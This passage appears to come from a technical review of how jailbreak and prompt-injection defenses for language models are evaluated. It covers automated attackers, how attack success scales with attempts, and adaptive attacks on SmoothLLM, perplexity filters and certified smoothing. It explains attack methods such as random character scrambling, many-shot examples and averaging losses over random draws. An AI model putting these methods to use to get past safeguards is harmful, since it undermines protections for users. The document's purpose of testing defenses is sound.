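Developers and governments nevertheless kept using human red-teamers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan Arena competition that offered cash prizes for attacks on agents, including multi-turn attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, considers such competitions a better way to measure how well defenses will withstand real attackers, who keep adapting their methods to the target.

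By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting a large lead for its own automated attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack a varied group of defending models while those models learned to resist. The training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red tries an attack and uses the target's response to revise it before submitting a final version. It has no access to the target's weights but often has access to token probabilities.

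OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without the specialised training, roughly matched the human figure with a single attack per scenario and did better when it could query the target first.

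The 13% probably doesn't pool all the participants' successes, because in the original competition they collectively broke at least 35.1% of scenarios on every model, with Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. OpenAI must have counted human successes differently, or its copy of the competition must have differed from the original. If the 13% describes typical human attempts, the comparison favours GPT-Red, which could refine its attack through repeated queries before the final attempt counted. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's own models, while the participants faced 13 anonymous models from several companies. Its 71-point lead suggests that it may well be stronger than most participants, but doesn't show that it would beat all of them together.

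An academic attack from August 2026 supports the view that automated attacks have improved. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which develops a library of attack strategies on some models and then applies it to new ones without further training. With about 10 queries per case, PIMiner succeeded 76.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IPIArena, a benchmark that appears to come from the same competition.

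Participants in the competition succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten independent attempts at those rates would have a 59% chance of at least one success against Gemini and a 10% chance against Claude, so PIMiner seems to use its queries better than the average participant. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and judging may differ and human attempts aren't independent. PIMiner's sample may also be very small, since its percentages match 16 and 9 successes in 21 cases.

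On prompt injection, the gap between human red-teamers and automated attacks has narrowed, and automated attacks may now outperform typical human participants. The results for GPT-Red and PIMiner don't show whether humans or automated attacks would do better on multi-turn jailbreaks, where Li and colleagues found the largest human advantage.

OpenAI used attacks from the automated attacker GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-Red is no longer an independent test of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. Much of that improvement may be general, but R2D2 also resisted the kind of attack used in its training and then failed against a different template. People who haven't seen GPT-Red's attacks could try approaches that GPT-Red never learned, and OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming.

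## What does it mean when attack success levels off as compute grows?

Image researchers expected an attack's success rate to level off as the attack took more steps within a fixed distortion bound, but to keep rising until it reached 100% as the bound grew.

Neither expectation applies unchanged to language models. An attack on text can stop improving even when there are many working inputs it has not found, and the attacker's budget has several parts that behave differently.

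### What an attacker can have more of

| Budget | What an increase buys | Why success may stop rising anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation steps | More changes to the same string | The search is stuck, or cycles through the same strings |
| Queries | More calls to the defended system | The attack spends them refining one bad idea |
| Restarts | New searches from new starting points | Every search shares the same template or objective |
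| Replies per prompt | More random outputs from the same text | That particular text never works |
| Length of the added text | A larger set of possible inputs | The optimiser handles the larger set badly |

A tester who raises one of these learns little about the others. For example, a full GCG run makes many evaluations but is still one search from one starting string.

Length is the closest counterpart of the distortion bound because it limits which inputs the attacker may use, while the other four limit only how thoroughly the attacker searches.

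### Longer attacks

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the length of a many-shot attack on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in text before they answer. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the model doing what the attacker wants. The models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. One goal was to make the model answer 42 whatever the problem.

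Success rose with the number of tokens in the attack, as the premise from image research predicts. The premise is also better justified here than for GCG's fixed-length suffixes, because an attacker with room for more examples can always use fewer.

On requests for harmful information, the same attack's success rate stayed below 5%, but a language model that reworded the requests and learned from each refusal succeeded within a few attempts. A tester who looked only at the first attack might have called the models robust. Zaremba and colleagues blame the judge for much of the second attack's success, because the rewording often removed the harmful intent and left a question the model was allowed to answer. Still, adding more examples to the first attack could not have shown whether rewording works.

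When an attacker can set the embeddings directly, limiting the length of the vectors gives a bound similar to the one used for images. Without a limit, the optimised vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the size of normal embeddings, and success quickly approached 100% as Zaremba and colleagues added more of them. When they capped the vectors at the average length of a real token's embedding, attacks with enough vectors still worked well. But they were less confident in the capped results because the cap also made the optimisation harder. Lower success under a tighter bound can therefore result from poor optimisation as well as from the model's robustness.

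Attack success can also stay far below 100% as length increases, even on a model with no defense. In the tests on GPT-2, ARCA missed more than two-thirds of the known solutions even with ten times as many tokens as it needed. If success doesn't rise with length, there is good reason to suspect the attack, but only weak reason to suspect masked gradients.

### Two models with nearly the same curve

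Suppose that an attacker makes $n$ independent tries at each of $N$ prompts, and that each try at prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. The expected attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

Take 100 prompts, of which 60 are easy ($p = 0.05$) and 40 are hard. On one model the hard prompts have $p = 0.0005$, and on the other they are impossible:

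| Tries per prompt | Hard prompts at $p = 0.0005$ | Hard prompts at $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.6% | 59.6% |
| 200 | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.7% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 60.0% |

At 200 tries the two models are hard to tell apart. The tester doesn't know in advance that exactly 60 prompts are easy, so a score of 64 looks no more alarming than 60. Going from 100 to 200 tries breaks only about two more prompts on the first model, which is easy to dismiss as noise. But an attacker with 10,000 tries breaks nearly every prompt on the first model and no additional ones on the second.

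A long record of failed attacks has the same weakness. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented in June 2026 on 6,000 failed injection attempts. He thought that training against such attacks does appear to make them much harder, but that the failures were no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Even for the same approach, if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 0.05% per attempt, which is the rate of the hard prompts in the example.

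The formula fits restarts and repeated samples, but not the successive steps of one search, because each step depends on the last. Such a search can do better than independent tries because it uses the results of earlier steps, or worse because it gets stuck.

### Searches that stall

Attack success in Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. The search missed working attacks, since human participants together broke every scenario that both they and the search attempted. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would have helped more if spent on more parallel branches than on a longer run.

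The reported query counts cover only the cases in which the search succeeded. With PIGuard protecting GPT-5 Mini, the median was 82 queries, but the search succeeded in only 49% of cases, so the median over all cases is above 800. Leaving out the failures can make a defended model look easier to attack. When prompt sandwiching was used on the same model, the median fell from 58 queries to 38, although the success rate also fell, from 75% to 69%. The lower median may be due to chance, or sandwiching may have made some cases hard enough that the search failed, which would exclude them from the median.

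Some plateaus end abruptly. When Nasr and colleagues trained their reinforcement learning attack against Data Sentinel, the score stayed low at first because the attack's simple texts failed every time. Midway through training, the attack found a few texts that partly worked, refined them quickly, and ended with one that exploited details of the defense. A tester who stopped during the flat stretch would have wrongly concluded that the defense was robust. Against the other defenses, the score climbed more gradually.

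When Chen and colleagues raised I²-GCG's limit from 100 to 500 steps, its success rate against the perplexity filter also rose, from 88.0% to 99.3%, or from 18 failures in 150 attacks to one. The 500-step version could apparently stop as soon as a suffix worked, while the 100-step version ran to the end, so the extra steps may not explain the whole increase.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses random alterations instead of a guided search. It scrambles letters, changes capitals and replaces characters in the harmful request, then sends the altered request and checks the reply. If the reply isn't harmful, the attack makes a new random alteration of the original request. Earlier failures don't affect later alterations, so the formula for independent tries applies.

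"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its attack, which tries many altered copies of a request, on 159 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged the replies, and people reviewed every one it marked as harmful. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. The attack broke 41% of requests with 100 altered copies and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o it reached 89%. Against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, 10,000 tries broke 52%, about half of what a reinforcement learning attack later achieved. A tester could have run many more Best-of-N tries without learning how weak that defense was against a better attack.

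Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described the curves well:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a\,n^{-b}.$$

With logarithmic scales on both axes, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ plotted against the number of tries is a straight line. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 100 tries to 10,000 divided $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ by about 3.6. If the line continued, going to a million tries would divide it by 3.6 again, and the attack would break about 93% of requests. Hughes and colleagues tested shorter forecasts, using the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate at 10,000, and their average error for text was 4.4 percentage points.

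The equation assumes that every request can eventually be broken, so a good fit isn't evidence that this is true. For any positive $b$, the predicted success rate approaches 100% as $n$ grows. If 40 out of 100 prompts were immune, the measured success rate could still follow such a line for a while before leveling off near 60%. Hughes and colleagues say the trend suggests that the attack may eventually break any request, but that confirming this would take many more tries.

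Their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 did level off, because of grading errors. The attack stops trying a request as soon as the automatic judge marks a reply as a success. If a person later decides that the reply was harmless, the request counts as a failure, even though the attack never used its remaining tries. Enough of these errors produce a plateau that has nothing to do with the model.

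Hard requests in the benchmark can also produce a plateau. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of tries each one needed and found that the rankings were mostly similar across models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. If the same requests stay unbroken with and without a defense, they aren't evidence that the defense works. For circuit breakers the correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5, so that defense did change which requests were hard.

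### New prompts against more replies

With 500 tries on text, sending altered versions of a request got harmful replies to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as resending the original, depending on the model. But when Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had already worked once, only about 30% of the replies were harmful.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats altered prompts and replies as separate budgets. If the attacker makes $n$ alterations of each prompt and draws $m$ replies to each alteration, then

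$$\mathrm{ASR}(n,m) = \Big\langle 1-\big[\langle(1-p_{i,a})^m\rangle_a\big]^n\Big\rangle_i,$$

where $p_{i,a}$ is the chance that one reply to alteration $a$ of prompt $i$ is harmful, and the angle brackets are averages over alterations and over prompts.

Suppose that half of all alterations of a prompt work 20% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who draws ten replies to a single alteration has a 44.6% chance of success, compared with 65.1% for one reply to each of ten alterations. Drawing more replies to the same alteration can never raise the chance above 50%, but trying new alterations can bring it as close to 100% as the attacker likes. A tester who increased only the number of replies would therefore see success level off at half the rate that new alterations could approach. Biroli nevertheless finds that drawing more than one reply per alteration can be the more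 efficient use of compute.

Biroli also disputes the power law. In his model, the exponent slowly grows with the number of tries, so the share of unbroken prompts falls faster than a fixed power law predicts. This fits the earlier results, in which the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly in the attacker's favour and the forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts in a test, since the hardest remaining prompt determines how fast the last failures disappear.

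Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 alterations using data from at most 100. It treats a prompt that never broke as one that hasn't broken yet, which is better than dropping it or counting it as safe. But the model gives every prompt some chance of breaking, so it can't be used to identify immune prompts. Most of the evidence comes from adding random noise to the embeddings of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which build on earlier attempts.

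### Attempts in the 2026 system cards

Developers report a model's safety tests in a document called a system card. VentureBeat compared four companies' system cards from 2026 and found that only Anthropic's, for Claude Opus 4.8, showed how prompt injection success grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

Anthropic continued the practice with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Japanese site TechFeed describes the benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and two government institutes, as 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for other companies' models as well. The last column below applies the formula for independent tries, as if every scenario were equally hard:

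| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all scenarios were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than fifteen on Opus 5. But the success rate on Opus 5 shows no sign of levelling off. It was ten times as high with fifteen attempts as with one, and the published figures don't show what happens at 200. The attempts also appear to come from a fixed collection, so the results measure what an attacker gains by trying more known attacks, not by adapting them to the model.

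According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate of attacks on an older model rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all scenarios had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. The shortfall means that some scenarios were much harder than others, but it doesn't show that the harder ones were safe.

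Attack success also depends on which surface the attacker can reach. SuperAlign, a personal site, reproduces figures from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. The 78.6% and 57.1% rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the safeguards may have prevented attacks from succeeding in only three scenarios.

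Claude Mythos Preview had the flattest curve. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of its system card, reports a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and still near zero for 100. Anthropic later replaced the benchmark used for that test because its models had nearly saturated it. On the new benchmark, attacks on the later Mythos 5 succeeded 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts. The models differ, but the first curve may have been flat partly because the attacks were outdated.

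### The attacker's compute and the model's

With reasoning models, the defender has a compute budget too. In the arithmetic tests, Zaremba and colleagues let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against the attacks. For any fixed attack length, the success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased. The same happened in most tests of an agent reading a web page with planted instructions. Some attacks also failed when the model reasoned very little, because it couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

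However, the attacks were modest in scale. The automated red-teamer had at most 25 attempts. Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They succeeded at every level of reasoning, needing an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

An attacker may also be able to influence how long the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and become easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Unusually long reasoning could also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

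*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open models, using fixed sets of attacks. When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's study.

The result reversed for the reasoning itself. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases with no malicious text in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. Longer reasoning gives such text more chances to appear, so the repeated tries now come from the defender rather than the attacker. How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a model may mention a planted instruction only to reject it.

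*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most on models that are already robust. Less robust models benefited when the attack budget was small enough to keep the attacked inputs close to their training data. Whether the success rate stays flat as a model reasons for longer may therefore depend on the strength of the attack the tester chose.

### Does an expensive search protect a model?

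A defense that doesn't eliminate jailbreaks could still be useful if finding one took long enough. Jain and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, arguing that text optimisers were weak and required a lot of compute, which made adaptive attacks harder than they had been for images. They left open whether better optimisers would remove this advantage.

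Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They give the attacker large computational resources because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but only if an attack would need more than current technology can deliver. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in this sense.

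The results since 2023 mostly support them, because the effort needed to attack a language model can drop suddenly. Best-of-N needed about 6,000 tries per request to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues put many examples of compliant answers before each request, the attack reached the same success rate with 274 tries. The examples alone had succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. An attacker can reuse them for other requests, so most of the writing only has to be done once. Even without the examples, a run with 100 samples on GPT-4o cost only $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

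The need for many attempts is a better argument for a defense when the defender controls how many an attacker gets. A company can limit queries or suspend an account that sends thousands of scrambled requests, and someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to read it. For these systems, the success rate at a stated number of attempts is a useful measure of security if the limit holds. It is much less useful for an open model, which an attacker can download and query without anyone noticing.

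### What to vary before trusting a flat curve

As with the other signs, the tester first needs a comparison with the undefended model. If success levels off at a similar point there, the plateau comes from the attack or the benchmark. If it levels off only with the defense in place, several other changes can show whether working inputs remain:

- Split the queries among independent searches with different starting strings and templates. If ten short runs break prompts that one long run missed, the long run was stuck.
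- Raise the budget by a factor of ten or more, since doubling it can miss prompts that need thousands of tries.
- Increase the number of different prompts and the number of replies per prompt separately.
- Allow any length up to the limit, and let the attack reword the request as well as add to it.
- For a reasoning model, repeat the curve at several levels of reasoning and record how much the model actually used.
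- When a person overrules the judge, resume the attack on that request with the tries it has left.
- List the prompts that never broke, with the number of tries each received, and attack them with a different method. In the example with 40 hard prompts, 200 failed tries at one of them still leave room for a success rate of about 1.5% per try.

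## Do randomised and non-differentiable defenses hide the path to an attack?

Some language model defenses obfuscate gradients in the original sense of the term. A filter that either accepts or rejects a prompt has no useful derivative, and a defense that alters the prompt at random gives a different gradient every time. Image researchers found a workaround for each problem, and both have counterparts for text. However, the workaround for randomness takes much more compute, and published attacks have done far worse against randomised defenses than against filters.

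### The two remedies for images

For non-differentiable defenses, Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defense cleans an image with a function $g$ and passes the result to a classifier $f$. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the real defense to get the output, but computes the gradient as if $g$ had left the image unchanged:

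$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

For the toy classifier that rounds its score, BPDA amounts to using the slope of the unrounded score.

If $g$ changes the input more heavily, the attacker computes the gradient using a smooth function that behaves similarly, but still uses $g$ to compute the output. Using the smooth function for both made the attack useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

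The remedy for randomised defenses is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker knows which random changes $t$ the defense can make and how likely each one is, but not which one it will make next. The attack therefore targets the average output, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

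At each step, the attacker draws several random changes, computes a gradient for each, and follows the mean.

### Perplexity filters and random changes to text

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a language model finds a prompt. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG's strings had a perplexity above 1,000. The filter is deterministic and doesn't alter the prompts it lets through.

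SmoothLLM, by contrast, alters every prompt at random. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG's suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defense makes use of this:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, typically up to 20.
2. Change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Send every copy to the model and judge whether each reply is a jailbreak.
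4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies that agree with it.

If each copy independently resists the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the defense blocks the attack is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha = 0.8$ of resisting the attack, a vote over ten copies resists it 99.4% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the vote resists only 3.3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps the attacker when the attack text still works on most copies.

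To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails if at least $k$ characters of its suffix change and always works otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this rule with a probabilistic one, but still describes an attack as a request followed by an adversarial suffix.

Other randomised defenses alter whole tokens. Chen and colleagues tested two that change each token independently with 25% probability. Random replacement replaces the token with another from the vocabulary, and random masking replaces it with a blank. A second model then repairs the text before the main model reads it.

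### Scoring candidates through the whole defense

Text attacks don't need a close equivalent of BPDA, because GCG and its relatives compute each candidate's actual loss. They can include the complete defense in that computation, as I²-GCG does.

The counterpart of EOT is to score each candidate on several random draws and average the losses, which multiplies the number of model evaluations. A full GCG run scores 256,000 candidates, so ten draws for each would take 2.56 million evaluations. Robey and colleagues put a normal GCG run at about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, the averaged attack would take about 15 hours per request. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes the same kind of increase in its tests on SmoothLLM, where every candidate needs six replies from the model.

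Ten draws may not be enough, either. Suppose all 512 candidates in a round work on 10% of altered copies. On average, six or seven of them would work on at least four of their ten draws by luck alone, and the attack would pick one of these even though it is no better than the rest. An attacker can reduce this problem by retesting the most promising candidates on fresh draws.

Randomness in a text defense can also hinder a gradient-free attack, which still has to work out which candidates are better. Chen and colleagues call this effect obfuscated optimisation. It makes one of the warning signs less useful, because a gradient-free search may not beat a gradient attack if noisy scores mislead both.

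### The adaptive attack on SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues state as a formal proposition that GCG can't adaptively attack SmoothLLM, because the defense is non-differentiable. Attacks using BPDA refuted this reasoning for images. It is even weaker for text, where an attacker can run GCG's search without the gradient.

They nevertheless tried to attack their defense, first by averaging the gradients over several altered copies, as in EOT. But changing characters also changes how the tokeniser splits the text, so the copies had different numbers of tokens and their gradients couldn't be averaged directly. They then built a substitute that alters tokens instead of characters, ran GCG on it, and used the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These suffixes worked no better than ones optimised against an undefended model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this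 conclusion two years later.

The mismatch only prevents an attacker from averaging gradients. The loss is a single number however many tokens a copy has, so an attacker could have averaged the losses over copies with altered characters and kept the best candidate. Robey and colleagues instead transferred an attack from a system that damages text differently, so the attack's failure is weak evidence that no suffix survives SmoothLLM. Zhan and colleagues had more success against a related defense when they optimised strings to survive paraphrasing.

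The original evaluation also included PAIR. Each cell gives the attack success rate on Vicuna, then the average for Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Defense | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% / 24% | 82% / 53% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% / 0.5% | 81% / 36% |
| SmoothLLM | 1% / 0.75% | 47% / 21% |

Both defenses stopped GCG almost completely, but PAIR still succeeded on nearly half of the requests to Vicuna with SmoothLLM, and with the filter it succeeded on almost as many as it did with no defense. This is probably because PAIR writes ordinary sentences, which have low perplexity and keep their meaning when a few letters change, and not because the defenses mask a gradient.

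### The same attack with and without knowledge of the defense

Chen and colleagues ran I²-GCG on 50 AdvBench requests with a suffix of 20 tokens. In the black-box test, they optimised the suffixes on the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. In the white-box test, they optimised through the complete defense. Robustness is the share of replies that contain a standard refusal phrase, so a harmless reply without one counts as a successful attack. The ranges cover Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B:

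| Defense | Type | Robustness, black-box | Robustness, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Deterministic | 70–100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt (ICD) | Deterministic | 94–100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | Deterministic | 86–100% | 0% |
| Optimised protective prompt (PAT) | Deterministic | 86–100% | 0–2% |
| Random token replacement | Randomised | 92–100% | 82–86% |
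| Random masking | Randomised | 86–100% | 80–88% |
| SmoothLLM | Randomised | – | 62–68% |

In the black-box test, the deterministic defenses looked about as strong as the randomised ones, but they had almost no effect once the attack was adapted to them. Being non-differentiable gave the perplexity filter no lasting protection, because the attack only required knowing which candidates got through.

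The randomised defenses kept most of their apparent robustness, but Chen and colleagues think the attack missed many suffixes that work. They therefore regard the 62–88% as a loose upper bound and expect true robustness to be quite low. They argue that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. For example, an attacker could add an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, and a safety detector would then reasonably classify the whole prompt as harmless.

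That argument shows that a detector's answer can change, not that the attacker gets anything harmful, since a model that follows the added instruction will refuse. A result from the black-box tests is better evidence. One of the other attacks fills the prompt with five examples of a model complying with harmful requests and doesn't adapt to any defense. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defense, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement. This fixed attack got past random replacement 84% of the time, while I²-GCG, with full knowledge of the defense, did so 18% of the time.

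On an image classifier, such a margin would suggest gradient masking. Here, however, the fixed attack uses a much longer prompt, so it reaches inputs that a 20-token suffix can't. Some of the replies may also be confused answers to damaged text rather than harmful ones. Still, by the paper's own measure, 82% is not the worst case for Vicuna once the attacker can write more than a short suffix.

The attack may also have lacked a counterpart of EOT, because Chen and colleagues write its objective as the loss of a fixed function, with no average over random draws. If the code does the same, each candidate's score depends partly on the random draw. If I²-GCG succeeded nearly every time with the randomness fixed, as in the 2019 guide's check, that would mean the random draws had stopped it, and a tester would know to use more compute for averaging.

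### How a certificate works

Because attacks can only lower the estimate of robustness, Chen and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed minimum by randomised smoothing. The guarantee applies to a safety detector, a model that they prompt to decide whether a request is harmful. The smoothed detector gives a score, which is the share of randomly altered copies that the underlying detector flags, and it treats a request as harmful if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. With random masking, the calculation works as follows:

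1. Take a harmful request, mask each token with probability $\beta$, and ask the detector about the result. Repeat this a million times and compute $p_A$, a cautious estimate of the share of copies it flags.
2. Suppose the attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks happen to cover all of them, and the detector sees the same text as it would have seen without the attack.
3. Assume the worst about all other copies, namely that the detector flagged them before the attack and misses every one of them afterwards. The score is then still at least $p_A - (1-\beta^d)$.
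4. Find the largest $d$ for which this minimum reaches $\tau$. This number is the certified radius.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.995$, the guaranteed score is 0.095 after one replaced token and 0.005 after two. After three, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Chen and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.000046, which makes the certified radius two tokens, but with $\tau = 0.1$ the radius would be zero.

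The calculation for random replacement is more complicated but follows the same principle. With a GPT-4o detector and $\beta = 0.1$, the average certified radius on the 50 requests was 2.02 tokens, compared with 1.54 for a Llama 3 8B detector. The GPT-4o result is close to the useful maximum for such short requests because, by the researchers' own annotation, an attacker could replace an average of 2.12 tokens before a request lost its harmful meaning and no longer needed to be flagged.

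In the suffix setting, Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, added padding at the end, and altered everything after those ten tokens with $\beta = 0.25$. The Llama 3 8B detector then had an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. The formula allows little more at these settings, where the radius could not exceed seven even if the detector flagged every one of a million masked copies. Raising $\beta$ gives larger radii, and at $\beta = 1$ the radius is infinite because only the first ten tokens of the prompt reach the detector. A large radius may therefore mean that the detector ignores most of the prompt.

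### The gap between the attack and the certificate

An attack and a certificate together give a range for true robustness. It can't be higher than the share of requests on which the best attack failed, or lower than the share with a certificate for an attack of that size. For random masking on Llama 3 8B, I²-GCG puts the upper limit at 80% for suffixes of 20 tokens. The lower limit is 0%, because no certificate at these settings covers suffixes longer than seven tokens. This range is only approximate, since the attack results measure whether a model refuses, while the certificate covers a detector's decision.

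The two limits would be closer for an attacker who can replace only one or two tokens, but real attackers have no reason to accept that restriction. The certificate covers only the replacement of existing tokens, so inserting or deleting one token falls outside it. The suffix result covers changes within the padded region, not an added suffix of any length. Rewording a request or wrapping it in a fictional scenario typically changes far more than seven tokens. If a harmful prompt gets past the detector, the certificate does not limit what the main model will write.

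The threshold also makes the certified detector hard to use. The detector treats a prompt as harmful if about one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful, so measuring the score reliably takes tens of thousands of detector calls per prompt, compared with about ten model calls for SmoothLLM. It would block a harmless prompt if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the altered copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from one benchmark, and they say this test doesn't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in six representative configurations, the average certified radius fell to zero.

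### Fluent jailbreaks against randomised defenses

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested what happens when an attack doesn't depend on fragile strings. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, mostly from public sources, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They didn't adapt the prompts to any defense. Four of the models refused all 100 without a defense, so most of the information comes from the other two:

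| Defense | Average ASR, six models | Phi-4 14B | Granite 4.1 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Random masking and repair | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

Semantic smoothing, a defense from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), votes over paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites of a prompt instead of copies with damaged characters. Like SmoothLLM, it didn't lower the average. Pratap and colleagues explain that the harmful content of a fluent prompt lies in its meaning, which survives small random changes and faithful rewriting. A model that reconstructs masked words from their context also restores the attack.

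They also conclude that defenses sometimes make models less safe, mainly because the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. This is possible, since Best-of-N jailbreaking uses similar random changes to attack models, but the results for the perplexity filter cast doubt on it. The filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 records, so its results should match those with no defense. Yet the success rate on Phi-4 was 13 points lower with the filter, and Gemma 4 31B, which had refused every prompt without a defense, complied with 5% of them. Differences between runs can evidently be almost as large as the 14-point rise attributed to SmoothLLM. The fall from 56% to 28% on Granite with random masking is too large to dismiss in the same way, but the same defense did not protect Phi-4.

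## Can the way success is judged create a false signal?

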